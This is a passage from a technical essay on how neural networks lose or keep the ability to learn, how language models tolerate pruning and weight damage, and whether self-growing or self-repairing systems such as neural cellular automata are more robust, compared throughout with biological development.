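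They also tried a training method designed to find wide valleys directly. Each step moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. When models trained this way were fine-tuned on computer code, their loss on the original text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary models that had learned the code equally well. The advantage grew with the length of pre-training. The method roughly doubles the computation per step, so they also tried using it for only the last 50 billion tokens, on a model that had already trained on 4 trillion. This reduced forgetting after maths fine-tuning by 31%.

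A remedy that takes less compute is stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to four billion weights with different amounts of weight decay. In a one-billion-weight model with long pre-training, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the best model before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best model afterwards. Engineers who choose their settings by testing the model before fine-tuning will therefore tend to choose one that performs worse after it.

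It may not be necessary to change pre-training at all. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B and then removed most of it by changing how fine-tuning begins. Instead of switching abruptly, they trained on a mixture,

(1 − α) · old loss + α · new loss,

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1. The longer-trained copies then did as well as the others or better, and on one of the two fine-tuning sets the best result came from the copy with the most pre-training. Mixing in a fixed share of the old text throughout also helped. Both methods need the original training data, or something close to it, which people who fine-tune a model that someone else has released often don't have.

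Catastrophic overtraining is therefore real but modest in models of about a billion weights, and engineers can reduce it in several ways. It is poor evidence for Levin's complaint because, like the forgetting that worries Erden and Faltings, it is a loss of what the network learned earlier.

### Networks that stop learning

Loss of network plasticity is closer to what Levin has in mind. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after 250 passes through 1,200 photographs. The tasks were about equally hard, so a falling score would mean the network had become worse at learning. On the early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of new photographs right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a network with no hidden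 layers, or worse.

Training can fail even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, which may have been enough to cause the collapse.

Many of the networks' units had gone dormant. In a common type of network, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so training doesn't adjust them and the unit cannot recover. Other units became near copies of one another, and the weights grew large. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, while shrinking all the weights and adding a little noise to them reduced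 it. Whether noise during training keeps a network adaptable evidently depends on the kind of noise.

The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. The computer keeps a running score u for each unit,

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and the sum adds up the sizes of its outgoing weights. From time to time the computer picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The replacement therefore has no immediate effect on the network's behaviour. It would also have the lowest possible score, so the computer protects it for its first 100 or 1,000 updates. In one experiment a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates. Over roughly a million updates, that comes to about ten replacements per unit, concentrated on the least useful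 ones. In that experiment the network had to recognise more and more kinds of object, up to 100. Ordinary training ended 5% below a network that started afresh, and continual backpropagation removed the gap.

Resetting units resembles the turnover of tissue such as the lining of the human gut, which replaces most of its cells within a week. But the gut discards cells mainly because of their position and age, whether or not they are useful. Each new cell carries the same genome as the old one and responds to signals from its neighbours, so the tissue stays much the same. A reset unit starts with random connections and could take on any job, so replacing units preserves the network's ability to change. The developing nervous system is a closer parallel, because many of its nerve cells die when they fail to get enough of a survival signal from the cells they connect to. This selects cells by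 usefulness, but the body mostly does not replace the ones that die.

Language models also lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of a language at a time. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese from the start. Larger ones improved at first and then got worse, with the decline beginning after seven rounds in a model with 83 million weights. The decline also appeared when they mixed all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. The effects were small, and none of the changes they measured inside the networks explained them.

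The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins was roughly

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights. A tenfold larger model therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. For a billion weights the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, reasonably close to where Springer and colleagues saw OLMo-1B begin to suffer. For seven billion it gives about 9 trillion, which would explain why they saw no harm in the larger model at 3 trillion. It also suggests that some current models are past the limit. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the formula would put the start of its decline at about 10 trillion. That is an extrapolation to a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment.

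Earlier training can also make later learning faster. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trained them on a two-button game. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards at the same moments whatever it answered. The design comes from experiments in which dogs that could not stop an electric shock later failed to escape one they could have avoided. On a new task, the copies that had controlled their rewards improved more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points.

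Copies that had received no rewards learned about as slowly as the twins, so control had helped and its absence had done little harm. The twins might simply have practised different answers, so Schulz repeated the experiment with the same fixed answers for both copies, and control still helped. The game is tiny and the model small, but the result suggests that a network's history can make it better or worse at learning in ways that can't be seen in its current answers.

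### First experiences and fresh starts

In reinforcement learning, a network's earliest experiences can do lasting damage. Many systems store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so the first few get the most use. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exaggerated the effect by training a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 steps. It had not recovered after nearly a million more steps. In a milder version of the problem, a new network learned well from the experiences that a failing one had collected, which showed that the data were not at fault.

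This suggested the drastic remedy of wiping some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the stored experiences. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly, and generally ended up higher than without resets. Nikishin and colleagues found that resets worked even where penalties on large weights and dropout did not. They reset all of the small networks, but only the last layers of deeper ones. Partial resets are a little like metamorphosis in the hornworm moth, which rebuilds much of the brain and spares the rest.

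After a full reset, a simulated robot can relearn its task from stored experience in hours. Resetting a large language model is very expensive, but Dohare and colleagues note that developers often do it anyway, discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together.

### The student who practised for 10,000 hours

A network could keep all its plasticity and still be tied to its history by learning only what it practises. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He offered as evidence the puzzling fact that models scored very well on hard tests, yet a model asked to fix a bug in a program might introduce a second bug and then, when told about that one, bring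 back the first.

Sutskever's explanation compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because companies choose reinforcement learning tasks partly with the published tests in mind and then train on enormous numbers of those tasks.

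Sutskever also considered whether evolution could explain the human advantage. It probably explains much of it for seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution never selected our ancestors for programming. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning rather than a large store of inherited knowledge.

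This argument has some gaps. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever replied that such students have an "it" factor, which names the difference without explaining it. The student has also had about twenty years of varied experience. Programming could draw on much older abilities, such as planning and language. A general method of learning could also be inherited. It would take far less information to specify than a brain's wiring, so a small genome could carry it.

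Still, some experiments support Sutskever on reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their models, then rewarded them for correct answers to maths problems and let them try each problem 16 times. With more training, the models became more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. But beyond four passes through the training problems, the number of problems they solved at least once in 16 attempts fell considerably.

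A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt will solve about 81% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Suppose that training raises its chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Its average score rises from 10% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts falls to 50%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this kind of narrowing to interference. The model trains on its own attempts, so the problems it happens to solve early receive most of the reinforcement, and learning from them harms its performance on others. These results come from small models or particular training methods, however, and developers have reasons to design around the problem.

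### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence against the idea that models only repeat their training came in 2026, when AI models were used to solve problems that nobody had solved before, so they could not have copied the solutions. In July the mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, discussed a counterexample found with the AI model Fable to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao noted that it was extremely quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force. In October OpenAI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

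These results rule out a crude version of Sutskever's claim, in which a model fails as soon as it leaves its training examples. They are less decisive about the two students, because models have had an enormous amount of practice in mathematics, and the student with 10,000 hours might well be the one to solve an open problem. Sutskever's claim was about how much practice a learner needs and how far the benefit spreads to other work.

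*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. We would expect this gap if models improve mostly where they train, because a computer can reward a correct proof automatically but cannot easily reward good judgement. But the gap could also arise because open-ended work is harder to score and people may disagree about what counts as doing it well. The gap would be better evidence for Sutskever's view if people equally practised at verifiable tasks did not show it.

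Models can also adapt without changing their weights. Since GPT-3 in 2020, language models have been able to pick up a simple task from a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives them. Only the activity inside the network changes, rather like a cell that changes which genes are active but keeps its genome. An embryo's flexibility during development is also mostly of this kind, so it may be wrong to compare it with a network's ability to change its weights. But models gain the ability to adapt from the prompt through long pre-training, so in this case a large training history makes a system more flexible.

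Test-time training briefly trains a copy of the model on the examples that come with each new problem, uses that copy to answer, then discards the changes. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC, a set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. A model with eight billion weights solved 53% of a public set of these puzzles, and the temporary training raised accuracy as much as sixfold over ordinary fine-tuning.

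CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025, has no training history. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of about 76,000 weights, initially random, to give the shortest possible description of that puzzle, including the missing grid. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on an ordinary graphics card. Of these methods, it is the closest to an embryo that has to work out its situation from scratch. But Liao and Gu designed the network around the regularities of such puzzles, for example by making it treat colours as interchangeable and handle rotated and reflected grids alike. This built-in knowledge supplies part of what evolution supplies to an embryo. Systems with long training histories do much better. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on many of the public puzzles, scored 76% on a hidden set.

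### Animals lose plasticity too

Levin's contrast between trained networks and embryos would be misleading if it left out adults. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of a kitten shut during its first three months. When they reopened it, the eye was healthy, but the kitten was nearly blind in it because cells in the visual cortex had stopped responding to it. Much longer closure in an adult cat had no such effect. The young brain was easier to change and therefore easier to harm, and the adult brain could not easily undo the damage.

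This resembles primacy bias, but the cause is different. A network's units go dormant as a side effect of training, while the brain appears to close such periods actively, partly by building a mesh of molecules around some nerve cells. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats, and closing one eye affected their brains again. An animal may benefit from this stability once it has learned to see. Ageing is harder to describe as a benefit, because cells accumulate damage and tissues repair themselves less well.

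Most animal lineages avoid accumulating this wear because each generation starts again from one cell. The egg can even reset an old genome. In 1996 researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg without a nucleus. The nucleus still held the instructions for a whole sheep, even after years in a specialized cell.

Discarding an old network and training a new one is similar to reproduction. However, developers pass on the training data and the program, so the new network has to learn everything again, whereas an embryo inherits gene regulatory networks that already work and loses only most of what its parents learned during their lives. A fair comparison would therefore be between an embryo and an untrained network with its training procedure, or between an adult animal and a finished model.

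Planarians that reproduce by splitting show that a lineage can stay adaptable without ever starting afresh from an egg. They are the closest parallel among living things to continual backpropagation, although their stem cells replace all the working cells, not just the least useful ones.

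## Do machines that grow or repair themselves become more robust?

Resetting little-used units keeps a network able to learn, but it doesn't restore what the network has lost. Levin wants engineers to go further and make machines that build and rebuild themselves as bodies do. He expects these machines to be less fragile than the ones we have. Whether he is right depends partly on how fragile ordinary machines are, and large networks tolerate some kinds of damage surprisingly well.

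### What an ordinary network can lose

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. Each layer adds a correction, f, to a running list of numbers, h:

h ← h + f(h).

Deleting one layer removes one correction, and the later layers still receive nearly the same numbers as before. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports tests on 31 layers of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta with about 200 million weights per layer. For 21 of those layers, removing that layer alone raised the model's perplexity by less than 0.5. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts as badly as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

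Larger models can lose more layers at once. Llama-3-70B kept 95% of its average score on a set of standard tests with a fifth of its layers removed, and 91% with 30% removed, according to *The Structural Scalpel* (2025). Engineers can also replace the missing layers with a simple linear formula, which needs no retraining. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that this repair changed the best choice of layers to remove from a scattered set to a single block of neighbours.

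In many standard tests, a model only has to choose among a few answers, which hides much of the damage. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Its score on general knowledge declined slowly, but its score on competition maths problems, which take thousands of tokens of working, fell to near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Retraining on 10,000 examples helped but left the model far below its original level.

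Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 91% of its performance on multiple-choice tests. On school maths problems, the intact model scored 79.3% and the damaged one 0.9%. Retraining on the same kind of problem raised its score only to 51.5%. Removing even a single middle layer could cause errors in sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6.

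A network that survives the loss of 200 million weights can still fail when a single weight changes. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that multiplying one weight in LLaMA2-13B by four made the model produce nonsense. That weight rescales one component of the network's internal state. Changing other weights of the same kind had no noticeable effect.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few such critical weights to zero in OLMo-1B, the model that showed catastrophic overtraining. Its perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and its score on a four-choice science quiz fell from 61% to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In the seven-billion-weight version, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Three other models also collapsed. In five more, the researchers chose weights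 by size alone, and zeroing the largest had no effect. So size alone doesn't identify a critical weight, and those five models may or may not have any.

Random faults will seldom hit a critical weight. In OLMo-1B, nine weights produced the largest spikes of activity on all 1,000 texts tested. If those are the critical ones, a fault in a randomly chosen weight would hit one of them about once in 140 million times. This tolerance of most faults and vulnerability to a few resembles what Doyle and his colleagues called "robust yet fragile", except that nobody designed the protection. Networks tolerate most damage because of how their layers' outputs add up, and the weak points are an accident of training.

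### How engineers handle faulty hardware

The machine corrects most hardware faults before they reach the network. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming showed how to do this with far fewer spare parts than von Neumann's voting needs. To protect four bits a, b, c and d, the machine stores three check bits, which record whether a + b + d, a + c + d and b + c + d are odd or even. If a flips, the first and second checks fail. If b flips, the first and third fail, if c flips, the second and third, and if d flips, all three. If only one check fails, the check bit itself has flipped. The pattern of failures therefore identifies any single faulty bit, and the machine flips it back. Server memory typically uses eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single error and detect any double one.

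When a whole chip fails, engineers restart from a saved copy. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. The computer saves all the weights at regular intervals, so a failure costs only the work since the last save. If saving takes time S, failures come on average every M, and τ is the time between saves, the fraction of time lost is roughly

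S/τ + τ/(2M),

which is smallest when τ = √(2SM). With a one-minute save and a failure every 180 minutes, the best interval is 19 minutes and the loss is about 10%, plus the time to restart.

Both methods need an exact record of the state they restore. Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* that they also depend on someone having foreseen the fault. Both can miss a chip that miscalculates without raising an error, and neither helps if the broken part has no replacement. An embryo has no saved copy of its body, so perhaps machines could manage without one too.

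### A picture that grows from one cell

The usual test bed is the neural cellular automaton, the kind of grid that Hartl and colleagues evolved to form a flag. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained one to grow a picture of a lizard on a grid of 72 × 72 cells. Each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so training can use them for memory and signalling. At each step the computer does the following for every cell.

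1. It collects 48 numbers: the cell's own 16 and, for each of these, how steeply the value changes across the surrounding 3 × 3 block from left to right and from top to bottom.
2. It feeds them through a small neural network, which returns 16 proposed changes. All cells use the same network, with 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights.
3. It adds the changes to the cell's state, except in cells that chance has picked to skip this step. Masumori and colleagues mostly let a fifth of the cells skip, and the original version let half.
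4. It sets the whole state to zero if no cell in the 3 × 3 block has an opacity above 0.1. This keeps cells from appearing in empty space.

For a cell with state s, the update is

s ← s + m · f(p),

where p is the list of 48 numbers, f is the shared network and m is 0 if the cell skips the step and 1 otherwise. The random skipping means that the cells can't rely on a common clock. Because each cell receives information only from its immediate neighbours, a signal travels at most one cell per step.

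Training starts from a single living cell. The computer runs the grid for 64 to 96 steps, compares the colours with the target picture and works backwards through all the steps to adjust the weights. This alone would not control what the grid does at step 1,000, so the computer also keeps a pool of 1,024 grids from earlier rounds. In each round, it takes eight of them, replaces the worst with a new single cell, runs all eight for another 64 to 96 steps and puts them back. A grid that goes through ten rounds has run for about 800 steps, so the network also learns to keep a finished picture stable.

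### Repair with and without practice

Alexander Mordvintsev, Levin and two colleagues introduced these growing grids in 2020. Grids trained only to grow from one cell often fell apart or kept growing when run past the training period. Grids trained with a pool held their shape, and one that grew a lizard could also regrow much of what the experimenters cut away, although its training had included no damage. Others repaired themselves less well. Mordvintsev and colleagues then erased random circles from some of the pool's grids during training, which made repair much more reliable.

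Later work gives some idea of when repair appears without training for it. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural network with logic gates, so each cell's state is a short list of zeros and ones. They trained a 16 × 16 grid to form a checkerboard within 20 steps, without a pool or damage. The finished rule needs only five gates. On a grid four times as wide, they switched off a large block of cells, and the pattern formed correctly around it. When they switched the cells back on, the pattern filled the gap.

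Nobody trained this grid to repair itself, but each training run began with every cell set at random. A checkerboard with a hole in it is much closer to the target than a random grid, so training had in effect already covered worse damage. Miotti and colleagues also trained a version in which only 60% of the cells updated at each step. It made smaller errors after damage than a version trained with all cells updating together, which agrees with Hartl and colleagues' result that noise during growth favours corrective cells.

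Practice at repair matters more when a grid can make more than one pattern. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (Catrina, Plajer and Băicoianu, 2026) trained grids to produce textures such as lace. With one texture, training from a pool was enough for the grid to heal. With four or eight textures, a damaged patch tended to fill with pieces of the wrong ones. Training on damaged circles with a radius of 15 to 25 pixels fixed this. The grids then repaired circles of up to 35 pixels fairly well, but beyond 45 pixels the results depended on chance. Fine details often came back different even when the texture looked right.

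Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network*, measured recovery directly. If E is the difference between the grid's picture and the target, their score is

(E after damage − E at the end) / (E after damage − E before damage),

so 100% is full recovery and 0% is none. A grid trained without a pool scored −196%, which means that after the damage its error grew by nearly twice as much again as the damage itself had caused. A grid trained with a pool scored 59%. The pooled grids had also met damage in training, however, so the experiment can't show whether the pool or the damage made the difference. Cells that drew on a wider neighbourhood recovered 98%. Two ordinary kinds of image network, which draw the whole picture in one pass, scored 100% on the same test, so this sort of recovery isn't peculiar to cells.

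These results suggest that a grid repairs a state if it passed through similar or worse states during training. Levin's strongest claim is about embryos that cope with damage unlike anything in their lineage's past, and none of these experiments shows a machine doing that. The grids are closer to the mechanists' tadpoles, whose routine remodelling happens to correct some drug damage.

The experimenters also erased only the states of cells, never the shared network that does the repairing. On one computer the program stores that network once, but if each cell were a separate machine, each would need its own copy. Masumori and colleagues' lizard has about 500 living cells, so the copies would take about four million numbers, while the picture itself takes 40 × 40 × 4, or 6,400. The same storage could hold about 640 plain copies of the picture. An embryo uses extra storage in a similar way when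 it puts a whole genome in nearly every cell. This is a form of redundancy, though it looks nothing like von Neumann's voting.

### Circuits that rewrite their own gates

Barylli and colleagues applied the same idea to circuits, which, unlike pictures, compute something. Each gate in their circuits takes four bits and looks up its output in a table of 16 entries, one for each possible input. A two-input AND gate, for example, has the table 0, 0, 0, 1, and if a fault flips the last entry, the gate always outputs 0. Their circuits had 240 four-input gates in three layers between 12 inputs and 12 outputs. The wiring stayed fixed, and only the tables could change.

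A second network repairs the circuit. Its inputs for each gate are the gate's current table, a memory of 64 numbers, and the gate's depth in the circuit. It passes messages between gates that share a wire, then outputs changes to the tables. It applies the same weights to every gate and runs for many steps. To train it, Barylli and colleagues let table entries take values between 0 and 1, so that the circuit's error varies smoothly and ordinary training can reduce it. In use, the entries are rounded to 0 or 1.

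The repair network first had to build circuits, starting from gates that only passed on one of their inputs. It learned three tasks: reversing 12 bits, adding two six-bit numbers and multiplying them. On inputs kept out of training, it got every output bit right for reversal, 96% for addition and 84% for multiplication. Adjusting the tables directly by gradient descent gave about the same scores. These scores count single bits, so they overstate how often a whole answer is correct. If errors fell independently, 84% per bit would make only about 12% of the 12-bit products entirely correct.

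Barylli and colleagues then tested two kinds of fault. Soft errors, such as those caused by radiation in space, flip table entries that the repair network can overwrite. They started with circuits that added perfectly and trained the repair network on damage to 40 gates at a time. It recovered more than 99.99% of output bits in 26 steps, even when the damage was five times larger than in training. The repaired circuits usually gave the same answers as the originals but with different tables. The number of changed entries didn't depend on the amount of damage, whereas gradient descent changed more entries as the damage grew.

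That looks much like Levin's definition of intelligence, reaching the same goal by different means, but a fixed, trained procedure did it. With fixed wiring, the network needed no signal about which answers were wrong, so it must have learned addition during training. When every circuit had its own random wiring, the network needed an error signal. With that signal, it learned to reverse bits in circuits it had not been trained on, but not to add or multiply exactly.

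A permanent fault fixes a gate's output, so the circuit has to route its logic around that gate, which was harder. With 20% of gates stuck at zero, a repair network trained without damage kept only part of the circuit's function. One trained with such damage did nearly as well as gradient descent, though it did slightly worse on undamaged circuits. When 10% of the gates failed at once, a circuit under repair settled at about 97% of bits correct. That was far better than a circuit left alone, but gradient descent recovered more.

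The strongest result is therefore for soft errors, which engineers can already handle. A plain copy of all the tables would take about 500 bytes and would undo any soft error exactly. A copy can't help with gates that no longer work, and the repair network handled those well only after practice. The experiments also damaged only the gates, not the repair network, which can fail too, as von Neumann's voter can.

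### Bearing damage without repair

Some of these machines tolerate damage without undoing it. Guichard and Nichele (2026), in *MetaLearnNCA*, coupled two grids so that one learns to classify handwritten characters from a few examples by writing instructions into the other. They then replaced circular patches of the 28 × 28 instruction grid with random noise, each patch covering about 6.4% of the area. Accuracy was 98.0% with no damage, 93.4% with one patch and 81.8% with two, and with more patches it fell towards the 10% expected from guessing. The second patch lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as the first. The grid can't repair its instructions because it doesn't rewrite them after the examples are gone. Guichard and Nichele didn't test an ordinary network under the same damage.

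Faults in physical machines are harder to deal with than faults in simulated ones. Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, built cube-shaped bricks, each containing a small computer, and stacked up to 197 of them into a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table. Each brick ran its own copy of the same network and exchanged messages only with the bricks it touched. After about a minute, all the bricks in a shape agreed on which shape they formed.

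With 5% of bricks disabled, most shapes still gave the right answer nearly every time. The plane and the boat did almost as well with 15% disabled. The guitar did not, because one disabled brick in its neck could cut the body off from the head. The effect of the failures depended on where they fell, as it does with the critical weights of a language model. The system with local rules still had a weak point, but it was in the shape instead of the weights.

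### Does growing help?

The experiments so far are mostly about machines that repair themselves. Levin, and more explicitly Erden and Faltings, also think that machines should develop, with an inherited description that starts a process instead of listing the result. *The Cost of Becoming* (Saad Saoud, 2026) compared the two kinds of description under matched conditions by evolving controllers for a simulated walking robot. Each controller has 34 settings, and each genome has 34 numbers. With direct encoding, the numbers are the settings. With developmental encoding, they set the starting state of a small system whose parts interact over a series of steps, and the final state gives the settings.

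Both encodings started from the same genomes and had the same mutation rules, selection and number of fitness tests (5,760 per run). Saad Saoud ran each encoding 30 times, in paired runs. The medians were as follows.

| Measure | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best fitness at the end | 1.610 | 1.475 |
| Variety of controllers in the final population | 2.034 | 3.079 |
| Mutants that still worked | 90.6% | 64.8% |
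| Offspring of two parents that still worked | 99.7% | 76.3% |
| Offspring's fitness compared with the parents' average | −0.161 | −0.766 |
| Fitness lost when one module failed in the finished robot | 0.491 | 0.363 |

The difference in final fitness could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the paired difference ran from −0.342 to 0.176. The other differences are probably not chance. Development spread the controllers more widely and made inheritance less dependable, both because a small change in the genome passed through many interacting steps before it reached the robot. Mixing two good genomes was especially harmful. A third encoding, which transformed the genome once with a fixed formula, had the worst final fitness of the three, 1.270.

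Development had one clear benefit. When Saad Saoud set three cells of the developing system to zero with at least eight steps to go, the finished robot lost almost nothing (0.00125), but it lost 1.385 when the same damage came with two steps or fewer to go. If each step shrank a disturbance to a third of its size, a ninth of it would remain after two steps and less than a six-thousandth after eight, so steady damping is enough to explain a gap of this kind. Selection had never rewarded repair, and Saad Saoud doesn't describe the effect as repair.

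It is less clear that the benefit is worth having. A directly encoded controller is complete as soon as someone loads it, so it can't be damaged during development. Tolerating early damage is useful to an embryo, which has to develop, and perhaps to a robot that has to assemble itself on site. The advantage after a module failed in the finished robot is more relevant to engineers, but it was smaller. The study also tested only one robot and one kind of development, with a controller smaller than any network in this section. The drawback in inheritance matters mainly to engineers who evolve their systems, since gradient training doesn't mix two parents.

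Growth without a starting pattern may also be the wrong thing to copy. A fly embryo begins with Bicoid and other signals already in place. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation* (2026), Montero, Najarro and colleagues gave neural cellular automata a starting pattern too. One network drew a coarse pattern, and a grid of cells turned it into one of 20 small pictures. They trained the network and the grid together. The comparison grid had no starting pattern and instead received a signal specifying which picture to make.

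They trained both versions with each cell updating 75% of the time, then lowered this step by step to 25%. The grid with a starting pattern hardly got worse, while the one without it soon failed. A signal can get lost on its way through many unreliable cells, whereas a starting pattern is there from the beginning. The pattern helped only if the grid had been trained with unreliable cells, since both versions did badly with them after training with perfectly reliable ones.

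The starting patterns also saved space. The scaffolded grid had about 1,400 weights, against about 1,500 for the comparison, yet it lost less quality as the number of pictures rose from one to 16. The patterns didn't look much like the finished pictures, and making the network that drew them more powerful didn't bring them closer. In grids that grew outwards from an egg shape, the patterns became regular stripes, which Montero and colleagues compare to gene activity in the fly embryo. I don't read much into the stripes, because the network that drew them is built from sine waves and would tend to draw stripes anyway. Montero and colleagues had also hoped that scaffolds would make new pictures easier to reach, but they call that result underwhelming.

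### Size, cost and a fair test

The systems that grow or repair themselves are tiny compared with current models. MetaLearnNCA has about 118,000 weights, and Qwen3-8B has nearly 70,000 times as many. Barylli and colleagues' circuits have a few hundred gates, while the chips they hope to protect have thousands to millions. The tasks are also easy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best grid that Spitznagel and Keuper trained classified 73% correctly, but 54% if it was left running. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%.

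These grids take little space to store but a lot of time and memory to train. Spitznagel and Keuper compared a grid with 19,376 weights to an ordinary image network with 2.8 million. Each training step of the grid took eight times as long and needed 14 times as much memory, because the computer has to keep all 32 update steps to work backwards through them. Memory use grows with the cube of the grid's width. In a grid W cells wide, a signal needs W/2 steps to get from the centre to the edge, so the computer has to keep about W² × W/2, or W³/2, cell states. A grid 256 cells wide used 14.3 gigabytes for a single picture. Doubling the width should take about eight times as much, and the 512-wide grid did not fit on a 24-gigabyte card. Growing a compressed version of the picture brought the 256-wide case down to half a gigabyte, but it required an extra network to compress and restore the picture.

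A fair test at scale would need damage that restoring a backup can't fix, either because the lost hardware isn't replaced and the old weights no longer fit the remaining hardware, or because engineers can't reach the machine.

Experimenters could train three language models of about a billion weights with the same total computation. The first would be trained normally. The second would be trained with layers and single weights missing, much as Elhoushi and colleagues skipped layers. The third would include a repair network like Barylli and colleagues', whose storage and computation would count against the total. Each model would then permanently lose a quarter of its memory, in a pattern not used in training, and get the same small amount of computation to recover. Engineers could repair the first two with the best patches they know. The tests should include long reasoning and arithmetic,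 and some runs should also damage the repair network.

Shrestha and colleagues' Llama got back about two-thirds of its maths score, which is a rough benchmark, but it learned from answers that an intact copy had written. Recovering as well without that copy would be a real advance. If the third model recovered better than the second only from damage like that in its training, practice would explain its advantage, and engineers could get most of the benefit by damaging ordinary networks during training.
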